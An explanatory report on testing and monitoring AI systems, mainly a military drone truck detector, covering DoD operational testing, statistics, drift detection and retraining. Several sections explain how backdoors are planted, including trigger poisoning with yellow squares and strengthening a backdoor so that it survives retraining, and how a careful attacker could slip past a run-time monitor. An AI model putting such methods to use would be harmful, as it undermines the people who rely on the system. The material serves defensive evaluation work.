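Benchmarks are still useful for comparing models. Mondal and Bhardwaj want to replace them as the main form of evaluation, but acknowledge that they make standardised comparisons possible. The sepsis figures support this. Epic's own results overstated how well the first version would do at Michigan, but the second version beat the first at all four health systems, as those results implied it would.

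A fixed benchmark gradually loses its ability to separate the best models, as Esposito and Zhang explain in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). In their theoretical model, a question's power to distinguish between them is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z is the extent to which the question has leaked or developers have optimised for it. The function φ is highest when its argument is zero, so the most informative questions are about as hard as the best models can manage. As models improve, the easier questions stop helping to rank them, and new hard ones require scarce experts.

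A question that every leading model answers correctly can still reveal that a new version does worse than the last. If the old version always got it right and the new one doesn't, developers know that something has changed, even if the question has little to do with real work. They can also rerun such a test at little cost after every update, whereas the four-site study of Epic's second version appeared more than three years after the model's release.

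## What does operational testing add, and what does it still miss?

The hospitals and clinics that installed sepsis alerts and eye-screening software found out how well these tools suited them only after they started using them. Operational testing can provide some of that information beforehand, because typical users try the whole system in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense (DoD) has written rules for such testing. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers equipment of all kinds, and Manual 5000.101, which took effect the same day, adds procedures for AI.

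### The steps of an operational test

Suppose an army unit plans to use the truck detector on a drone to find supply convoys. Testers first define the conditions of use. Under the instruction, they take scenarios from the military's own plans for using the equipment, and they must consider all relevant natural and man-made environments, including extremes. For the truck detector, these might include fog, snow, darkness, camouflage and a weak radio link. Listing them makes the test more likely to include the inputs a degradation affects, which it must do to detect the degradation.

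Testers then choose cases that cover the list. The Department of Defense suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether combinations of features that occur in use also occur in the test. Testers also set the scope of the test according to the risks to the mission. They can give a dangerous condition a much larger share of the test than in a random sample, so that a loss of accuracy is more likely to exceed the safety margin and the sampling noise. If the detector loses 40 points of accuracy in fog and a quarter of the test takes place in fog, its overall accuracy falls by 10 points, compared with 0.8 points in the held-out test.

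The unit's own drone operators fly the missions with the hardware and software the military intends to deploy, so testers measure the same system that people will use. These missions would show, for example, what happens when the model receives compressed photographs over the radio link, or when engineers have shrunk the model to fit the drone's computer. Testers also measure the operators' workload, how well they can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly.

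The test also includes realistic threats, such as jamming and cyberattacks. Live fire testing, which accompanies operational testing, examines whether equipment survives attack. It must cover data poisoning, inputs crafted to deceive the model, and attempts to extract information from it. These tests therefore include inputs affected by the attacks that testers know how to stage.

During the missions, testers record everything unexpected. If they lose data that the plan requires, the test remains incomplete unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation waives the requirement. Good records help make the labels reliable. For example, testers who parked the trucks themselves know where they are, even in fog.

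Finally, testers judge whether the unit can do its job with the system (effectiveness), whether the system is reliable, safe and practical enough to use (suitability), and whether it survives attack. The test agency and the Director's staff each analyse the data independently. Judging missions instead of photographs gives more weight to errors with serious consequences, so a harmful loss is more likely to exceed the margin. One missed truck in a convoy of ten may not matter, but a false alarm that sends the drone to the wrong valley could ruin the mission. But a skilled crew may compensate for a degraded model by checking every picture, so that the success rate stays the same and only the workload measurements reveal the problem.

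### How often conventional systems fall short

The best available figures come from conventional weapons and other military equipment. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) compares the office's latest verdicts with those of the previous nine years.

| Verdict | Fiscal years 2016–2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 89 of 167 systems (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
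| Operationally suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Before an operational test, officials review the developmental results and check that engineers have eliminated known technical risks or reduced them as far as possible. Systems that reach the test have therefore usually done well enough in developmental testing, but about half still fell short in effectiveness, suitability or both.

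This evidence is indirect because the office does not list each system's developmental and operational results side by side, so the figures don't show how far performance dropped. The figures also leave out cases where the office had too little data for a verdict, which affected 10 of its 28 evaluation reports in 2025. The lower figures for 2025 may be due to chance, since the Wilson interval for 4 out of 11 runs from 15 to 65 percent.

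The reasons for the failures are more informative. In 2025 they included unreliable hardware and software, safety problems, poor training and weaknesses against cyberattack. Some systems could not complete one of their main missions, or performed poorly against their intended targets in certain conditions. A held-out set of photographs could reveal only the poor performance against targets, and only if it included those conditions. Much of what operational testing adds therefore concerns the equipment and people around a model.

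### Covering combinations of conditions

Conditions can be harmless separately but cause a failure together. If the drone has to work in clear weather or fog, by day or by night, and over tarmac or grass, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In combinatorial testing, testers systematically cover interactions between conditions. They can often do this with few trials by covering every pair of conditions instead of every complete combination. Here, four missions are enough:

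| Mission | Weather | Light | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Tarmac |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Grass |
| 3 | Fog | Day | Grass |
| 4 | Fog | Night | Tarmac |

Testers can choose missions so that any two conditions, such as fog and night, occur together in at least one of them. The number of missions saved grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen missions cover every pair of settings.

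The plan misses a failure that happens only when fog, night and grass occur together, because no mission combines all three. Running only one mission per pair of conditions may also miss a failure that doesn't happen every time. For example, a model that works 54 percent of the time in fog has a 54 percent chance of passing a single foggy trial.

Repeating the missions helps detect failures that happen only some of the time. DOT&E recommends design of experiments, a branch of statistics for getting the most information from a limited number of trials. If the unit flies each of the four missions eight times, it has 16 clear flights and 16 foggy ones, and it can use the same 32 flights to compare day with night and tarmac with grass. If it succeeds in 15 of the clear flights and 9 of the foggy ones, fog is probably a problem, since a gap at least this large would occur only about 4 percent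 of the time if fog made no difference.

However, a short plan can make it hard to tell what caused poor results. In the table, fog occurs only by day over grass and by night over tarmac. If the model performed poorly in those two combinations of time and surface whatever the weather, the results would look the same as if it performed poorly in fog. The unit would have to fly the other four combinations too to tell these explanations apart.

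The overall result also needs adjusting. The unit succeeded in 24 of 32 missions, or 75 percent, but half of those were in fog. If fog affects only 2 percent of real missions and the other conditions occur as often as in the test, the estimate for use is

0.98 × 15/16 + 0.02 × 9/16 ≈ 93 percent

### Thirty missions without a failure

An operational test usually has far fewer trials than a held-out test, because each one needs a crew, equipment, space and often people to play the enemy. Suppose the unit flies 30 missions and all of them succeed. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

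(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 percent. (The rule of three gives 10 percent.) The unit could still fail on almost one mission in ten. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 missions without a failure. If one mission fails, the unit needs 473 in total to show the same thing.

Counting the tens of thousands of photographs from these missions instead would not help, because photographs from one flight are not independent. Even the missions would not be fully independent if the same crew flew them all in one week. An operational test is therefore good at finding frequent failures but can easily miss rare ones. A system that fails on 30 percent of missions has almost no chance of completing 30 in a row, but one that fails on 1 percent will do so 74 percent of the time.

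### Simulation and earlier test data

Flying another 269 missions may cost too much, so testers also use simulation. They can combine real drones, operators in simulators and wholly simulated forces, and try conditions too dangerous or rare to stage.

Under the Department of Defense's instruction, a simulation needs verification, validation and accreditation before its results can count, unless the Director waives the requirement. Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended. Validation compares its output with reality and estimates the uncertainty. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is good enough for a particular purpose and range of conditions, so a simulation accredited only for clear weather could not be used for fog. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programmes had not set aside enough resources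 for this work.

Validating a simulator is hard when failures are rare. If it predicts that 1 percent of missions will fail, 30 successful live missions are consistent with that prediction, but also with a failure rate of 5 percent. Testers can make a more precise comparison by checking quantities that vary on every mission, such as the distance at which the model first detects a truck. Even then, thousands of simulated successes provide no evidence about how the model handles dirt on the lens if the simulator doesn't include dirt.

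Testers can also add data from developmental tests to the 30 missions. They first agree on criteria for which data are realistic enough to count, and they have to re-examine accepted data if the hardware or software later changes. If 100 developmental flights without a failure qualify, the total of 130 lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 9.5 to 2.3 percent. Flights with the contractor's best pilots in perfect weather should not qualify. DOT&E lists a lack of operational context in developmental testing among the limitations it found in 2025. Retraining an AI system changes the model, so testers also have to decide how much of the evidence from flights with the earlier version still applies.

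### What operational tests miss

Operational tests miss secret triggers as well as rare events. If the truck detector has a backdoor that responds to a yellow square, 30 missions without such a square will not reveal it, however realistic they are. Testers can stage an attack with a trigger of their own to see how the system and its users cope, but this doesn't show whether someone else has planted a different trigger.

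Operational testing can also miss attacks by future adversaries. The instruction tells testers to include the threats they expect during the system's lifetime, and to run follow-on tests when new threats or environments emerge. But testers can only guess at attacks that haven't been invented yet, and an adversary who learns what the test covered can choose a different attack.

Some known conditions are also impossible to stage. According to DOT&E, live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". Safety rules limit what crews can try, some networks are off-limits to simulated cyberattacks, and the range of modern weapons far exceeds the airspace available at test sites. Test plans often leave out arctic and tropical conditions. In 2025, the office judged the quality of testing in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. One reason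 for the lower ratings was that some tests used equipment that differed from the version in use.

An operational test can also repeat a mistake in the original list of conditions. The Air Force's experimental target-recognition program did badly with data from a second sensor. Testers who had planned only for the first sensor would have missed this failure, even with a real crew and realistic threats.

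### Testing the monitor

Since testers can't try every trigger, the National Academies committee proposes testing whether a run-time monitor notices the damage. A run-time monitor is software that watches a system during use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Testers could carry out the proposal in four steps:

1. Make a copy of the truck detector and plant a backdoor in it, without telling the monitor's developers what the trigger is.
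2. Put the copy into the complete system and have a typical crew fly a realistic mission.
3. Show the trigger, so that the model fails.
4. Record whether the monitor raises an alarm, how long it takes, and whether the crew responds correctly.

The monitor has no labels during a mission, so it cannot calculate accuracy and has to rely on indirect signs, such as the number of trucks the model reports. In the earlier example, a quarter of the photographs show a truck, and the healthy model flags 29 percent of them all, including false alarms. If the enemy paints yellow squares on every truck, the model misses every truck and flags only 5 percent of the photographs, all of them false alarms. A monitor that sends an alert when the model flags 10 or fewer of 100 photographs would detect this attack about 99 percent of the time. If the mix of photographs stayed the same, it would very rarely send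 a false alert about a healthy model.

But that mix could change. Over an empty desert, even the healthy model would flag few photographs, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. A careful attacker could also paint a yellow square on a single important truck, which would reduce the number of reports by only one, too small a change for this kind of monitor to detect. This is presumably why the committee recommends monitoring for attacks that aim to lower overall performance. To detect the missing truck, the monitor would need to compare the model's answers with independent information, such as radar data or the answers of a second model trained on different data.

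The proposal has the same statistical limit as other operational tests. If the monitor detects all of 30 staged failures, it could still miss up to 9.5 percent of failures of that kind, and the result is weak evidence about other kinds. But testers only have to anticipate the effects of the enemy's trigger, which are much easier to list than the possible triggers.

The Department of Defense's manual requires operational testers to support tools for monitoring the AI and intervening, such as automatic alerts, a way to disengage it, and a return to an earlier version or safer mode. Some systems may lack these tools. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that when Congress's audit agency asked about ten uses of AI, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs.

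### Cost, speed and the 2025 cuts

Operational testing takes time and money, and US officials disagree about how much of it they need. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Director's office in May 2025, he said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

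Sources disagree on the size of the cut. GAO reports 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, while Breaking Defense reports 126, of which 106 were filled. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which criticises the reorganisation, puts the loss at about 74 percent of the staff and almost 80 percent of the budget. By January 2026 the office had 3.8 programmes per civilian post, up from between 2.1 and 3.0 before the cuts, depending on which staffing figure is right. The increase would have been much larger if the office had not also shortened its list of programmes.

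The remaining staff told GAO that they now had to oversee programmes outside their expertise, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls had increased. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Their warnings came just after the office had lost most of its staff, and GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops as a result. However, it is early to expect one, because such faults may appear only in combat.

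Critics also worry about systems that avoid full testing. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a fast track for prototypes and new equipment. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 programmes on this track were on the Director's oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the armed services could use the track to avoid testing required by law.

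Both sides can agree that one large test at the end of development suits AI badly. The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends involving these testers from the start and evaluating the model continually, because developers keep refining it. In January 2025 the department also issued a guidebook on testing software within a continuous cycle of development, security and operation, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. In December 2025 GAO recommended that test policies require early tester involvement, repeated testing and regular user feedback. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. DOT&E wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests.

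Continuous testing can save money, since faults cost less to fix when engineers find them early. But it doesn't clearly need fewer testers. Someone has to evaluate each new version, decide which earlier data still count and keep the simulations valid. Combining the types of test also makes independence harder to maintain, because operational testers then rely more on data that the developers helped to produce. Continuous testing is therefore a poor reason to cut the office that checks the results.

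### Rules and staff for generative AI

Manual 5000.101 still applied in July 2026, when the Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself) listed it without changes in *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The manual therefore still excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. Such systems are not exempt from operational testing, because the general instruction doesn't exclude them, but testers have no AI-specific procedures for them. The test office announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its policies and manuals.

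The US military has started to use generative AI in war. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires adopting leading models within 30 days of their release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law.

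Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers deserved removal, but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They also warn that if nobody has identified how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and stop using it, which would defeat the purpose of adopting it quickly. The 30-day deadline leaves little room for live trials. To show a failure rate below 1 percent in that time, testers would have to complete about ten missions a day without a failure. Much of the evidence would have to come from simulation, or from monitoring the model after it is in use.

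The staff responsible for AI policy are also stretched. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports 378 uses of AI across the department. It examines the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which issues guidance on testing AI and is separate from the operational test office. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office's Responsible AI Division, whose work includes assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April.

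The division's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they had no time to organise meetings because of other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The parent office has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Experts quoted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) want it to publish more about its work, as it did under its old name.

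## When should degradation lead to retraining, and what does retraining fix?

A system that passed its tests can still get worse in use. Its owners then have to notice the decline, find the cause and choose a remedy. Retraining the model on new data is one remedy, but it works for only some causes.

### Checking outputs against later answers

The most direct check compares a model's outputs with answers that people learn later. If ground patrols visit some of the places in the truck detector's photographs, its owners can count how many of the outputs for those places were right. Businesses may wait a long time for such answers. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that a bank may not learn of a fraud until a customer reports it, or of a loan default until months after it lent the money.

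Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, just as checking many subsets of a test set does. If owners run an ordinary test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate on new data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 percent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) introduces a test that owners can check after every new answer without making false alarms more likely.

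Their method first uses a held-out test to calculate U, an upper bound on the model's error rate before deployment. Each time a correct answer arrives, it recalculates L, a lower bound on the average error rate in use so far. It raises an alarm when

L > U + ε

where ε is the increase in error that the owners will tolerate. If the true increase never exceeds ε, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, a figure the owners choose. This holds however long the test runs. Owners can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit, such as the 10 percent error rate that a 90 percent accuracy requirement allows.

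A betting game shows how such a guarantee is possible. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the truck model's error rate is at most 10 percent. Each wrong output multiplies the gambler's money by 2.6, and each right one multiplies it by 0.822. If the error rate is exactly 10 percent, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.6 + 0.9 × 0.822 ≈ 1

so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being false. If half the photographs are foggy and the model's error rate is 26 percent, the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 30 photographs with known answers. (These multipliers suit a 26 percent error rate. The betting-based bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use don't require anyone to know the rate in advance.)

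The test needs correct answers for a representative sample of inputs. If patrols visit only places where the model reported a truck, they will never find the trucks it missed.

A long good record can also delay the alarm, because the method tracks the average error rate since the start. Suppose the model's error rate is 6 percent over the first 10,000 photographs, then rises to 26 percent when fog arrives. The average passes 10 percent only after another 2,500 photographs. Owners can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any of them, but they lose the lifetime guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classical result that the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ steps. With δ = 0.05, that average could be as low as 20 photographs, so owners would need a much smaller δ, such as 0.0001.

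### Why changed inputs need not mean worse performance

Owners who have no recent answers can check for changes in the inputs instead, for example by comparing the brightness and contrast of this week's photographs with those in the held-out set. But a large change in the inputs may do no harm. The truck model finds 96 percent of trucks and is right about 93.3 percent of photographs without one. If the share of photographs that show a truck rises from 25 to 75 percent, its accuracy becomes

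0.75 × 96 + 0.25 × 93.3 ≈ 95.3 percent

which is better than the original 94 percent. An alarm for changed inputs would go off anyway. It would stay silent if the customer decided that pickups now count as trucks, because the photographs would look the same as before, even though the model would fail its requirement.

People can't reliably judge by eye which changes are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered handwritten digits in several ways and tested whether a classifier's error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Shifting and distorting the digits arguably looked least harmful, but it was the only alteration for which the test consistently detected a rise that large.

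The researchers also added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 pictures. The model gave a set of possible labels for each picture, and they counted how often the set included the right one. With a tolerance of five points, only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. The fog did less damage when they let the model give larger sets. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on what users need from the model as well as on how severe the shift is.

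Input checks are also slow. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) notes that most methods for detecting distribution shift need many inputs collected during use. It lists timely detection as an unsolved problem, especially for inputs with many values, such as images.

### The same shift from two causes

Knowing that a shift is harmful is not enough to identify its cause. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Its records show that users are listening less. They may really have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave and the company may need to retrain the model. Or the software may have failed to match users to their listening records and entered zeros instead. In that case, the users are no more likely to leave than before, and the company should repair the software.

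Assuming the wrong cause of a shift can give a worse performance estimate than ignoring the shift. The researchers tried to estimate the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, without the correct answers for current examples. One common method gives more weight to older examples that resemble current ones. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when users really had become less active, but by 0.16 when a fault had replaced half the activity records with zeros. In the second case, assuming that F1 had not changed gave an error of 0.09.

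The paper's method, counterfactual model testing, estimates how well the model would have done on older examples with known answers if they had come from today's population and passed through today's faulty software. Suppose a fault has removed the age of 60 percent of current users. The testers delete the age from 60 percent of the older examples and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then weight the older examples to match current users on features the fault didn't affect, such as country, and score the model on the result.

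To find out whether a fault is worth repairing, they repeat the test without it:

repair gain = score without the fault − score with the fault

Both scores include all other known faults and use the current population, because the same fault can do more harm in one population than in another.

The researchers tested the method on public datasets into which they had inserted faults. When the fault was missing data, the estimates of accuracy were wrong by the following average amounts, in percentage points:

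| Method | Twelve benchmark datasets | Music subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changed | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Weight older examples to match current ones | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproduce both the fault and the population change | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimates for other measures and faults too. One exception was F1 for loan defaults with missing data, where assuming no change gave the best estimate.

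The researchers inserted five faults into a twelve-week simulation of the music service, in which correct answers arrived only after 37 days. In week 6, the software failed to find many users' profiles, but repairing this would have helped little. An error in how it recorded payment types mattered more. In week 12, repairing out-of-date activity records would even have lowered F1. The size of a fault was therefore a poor guide to which one to repair first.

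The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled. It can reproduce a population change only if the change shows up in features that the faults leave intact. The experiments also assumed that engineers had already identified the faults, and used tabular data instead of images. The results therefore support separating the two causes, but don't show how well the method would work on a drone's photographs or on real, undiagnosed faults.

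### Choosing a remedy

Ashmore and colleagues list four reasons a model may perform differently in use than in tests. The training and test data may not have represented the conditions of use, equipment that supplies the inputs may have failed, an adversary may have interfered, or the process the data describe may have changed. They consider the last especially troublesome when people change their behaviour in response to the model, as truck drivers might if they learned what the drone looks for.

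While owners investigate, they can limit the harm by grounding the drone in fog or having an analyst check every photograph. Some systems can switch to a simpler conventional program or a fixed safe output. The owners can then check for causes, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Rerun the stored held-out test on the model in use. If the score has dropped, the model or its software has changed, through a bad update or tampering. Return to the last version that passed.
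2. If the score is the same, check the equipment, for example by photographing a known scene with the drone's camera and a clean one. If only the drone's pictures are poor, clean or repair the camera.
3. If the equipment works, ask whether the right answers have changed. If pickups now count as trucks, relabel the old photographs and retrain.
4. If the errors share an odd feature, such as a mark on the roof, suspect an adversary. Find out where the new data came from before training on them.
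5. If the conditions are simply new, retrain if the model can learn them and they will last or return. Otherwise, restrict its use.

Degradation may have more than one cause, so owners should measure accuracy again after each remedy. For instance, returning to an earlier version would not help with fog if that version was not trained on foggy photographs either.

Retraining can also hide a fault that someone should repair. A model retrained on pictures from one drone's dirty camera may do well until someone cleans the lens. Other drones, with different dirt on their cameras, might not benefit at all.

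New data can help only if the inputs still contain enough information. If experienced analysts can't find the trucks in foggy photographs, the model probably can't learn to find them either, and the drone may need radar. This check is only a guide, because models sometimes use patterns that people overlook. The new labels must also come from something more reliable than the foggy photographs, such as patrols. Otherwise, the model may learn to miss the trucks that the analysts missed.

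### Retraining for fog

Suppose the unit moves to a coast where half the photographs are foggy, so the truck model's accuracy is only 74 percent. Developers collect 4,000 foggy photographs, with labels from patrols. They retrain the model on the old training data and 3,000 of the foggy photographs, and hold out the other 1,000, which come from separate flights. They then test the retrained model on those 1,000 and on 1,000 clear photographs that were not used in training.

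| Conditions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 54% | 88% |
| Clear weather | 94% | 93% |
| Half the photographs foggy | 74% | 90.5% |
| 2 percent of photographs foggy | 93.2% | 92.9% |

After retraining, the model scores above the 90 percent requirement on the coast, but it does slightly worse than before at its old base, where 2 percent of photographs are foggy. It gains 34 points on foggy photographs and loses one point on clear ones, so it is better overall only where more than 1 in 35 photographs (about 2.9 percent) are foggy. Units in places with less fog than that should keep the old version.

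The developers need fresh foggy photographs for this test because the model could have memorized the ones used for retraining. The 40 in the original test set are too few, since they would give a standard error of about five points, compared with about one for the 1,000 fresh photographs.

The check on clear photographs matters just as much, because a tester who checked only foggy ones would see a gain of 34 points and miss any loss elsewhere. If accuracy in clear weather had fallen to 91 percent, average accuracy on the coast would be 89.5 percent, and the model would fail.

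Even 90.5 percent does not establish that the model meets the requirement. With 1,000 photographs of each kind, the standard error of the average is

√(0.88 × 0.12/1,000 + 0.93 × 0.07/1,000) / 2 ≈ 0.65 points

so the 95 percent interval runs from about 89.2 to 91.8 percent. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 90 percent would score at least 90.5 more than a fifth of the time. For a score of 90.5 to rule out a true accuracy below 90 with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 4,600 photographs of each kind, or more if photographs from the same flight tend to go wrong together.

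The retrained model's average accuracy stays above 90 percent as long as no more than 60 percent of photographs are foggy. For the old model, the limit is 10 percent. If the customer requires 90 percent accuracy on foggy photographs alone, the retrained model still fails, and the unit should restrict its use or collect more data.

### Retraining on data an adversary can shape

Data collected during use reflect the conditions a model actually faces, which makes them valuable for retraining, but an adversary may control part of what the sensors record. Suppose the enemy paints yellow squares on the roofs of hundreds of harmless vans. Analysts correctly label the photographs "no truck", and the developers retrain on them. If the model learns to associate yellow squares with "no truck", the enemy can then hide its trucks by painting squares on them, even though every label is correct and nobody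 has broken into a network.

A new held-out set from the same flights would not reveal that a model relies on yellow squares, because in those photographs the squares appear only on vans. Relying on them may even raise the model's score. An old held-out set would not reveal the problem either, because it contains no yellow squares.

The National Academies committee calls this risk "an inherent trade-off in retraining with operational data that includes adversarial input". Keeping training and test data off operational networks makes tampering harder, but it also slows model updates when conditions change. Network security also can't stop an adversary from painting vans. Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each example came from, limiting how much any one area contributes, and looking for features that suddenly become common. An adversary might also provoke retraining, for example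 by using smoke to lower the model's accuracy, so an alarm should not start retraining automatically.

### A backdoor that survived retraining

Retraining on clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested this by backdooring a model to misclassify US traffic signs, then adapting it to Swedish signs as a user who downloaded it might. Such users commonly keep a network's early layers, which detect shapes and other visual features, and retrain only the last ones. The researchers retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with a US model that had no backdoor.

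| Swedish model | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From a strengthened backdoored model | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived because some neurons in the layers the user kept still responded to the trigger. To strengthen it, the researchers multiplied those neurons' input weights by 20 before the retraining. With the trigger present, the resulting model was about 25 points less accurate than the honest one, which is the 25 percent drop in the paper's summary. Without the strengthening, the difference was 8.6 points.

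The ordinary backdoored model scored 2.2 points higher than the honest model on clean Swedish signs, so it would have looked better in a held-out test on those signs. The strengthened model scored 4.4 points lower than the honest model, but a user with no honest model for comparison might not have noticed.

Partial retraining is a poor remedy for suspected tampering because the retrained model can inherit a backdoor from the original. In the TrojAI programme, even methods designed to remove backdoors often left part of them in place. Training every layer from scratch on trusted data would avoid inheriting the backdoor, but it takes more compute and gives up the benefit of starting from an existing model. If the backdoor came from poisoned data, training from scratch on the same data would probably recreate it.

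### Who approves an updated model?

The Department of Defense requires each programme manager to write criteria for when a system in service needs new operational testing. The programme's master plan must list the measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change. It must also include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or environment that could require more testing. Test plans must state when and how often developers will retrain the model, and which tests will follow. The department's manual lets each programme set its own criteria, which could be too loose.

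The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer submits a plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain and evaluate the model, and release the update. For example, the maker of an X-ray model might plan to add images from new scanners to the training data each year, and to release the retrained model only if it meets a set accuracy on both old and new scanners.

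An update needs no new submission if it is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the approved method. Departing from that method will probably require a new submission, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new review. The FDA recommends that plans include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will also consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit what those updates may change. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version of the guidance to August 18, 2025. The FDA's summary of that version describes the same three parts.

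The FDA's approach lets a manufacturer respond quickly to a foreseeable shift, such as a new scanner, but the manufacturer tests its own update. Under the Defense Department's approach, which may be slower, independent testers keep data that the developers never see.
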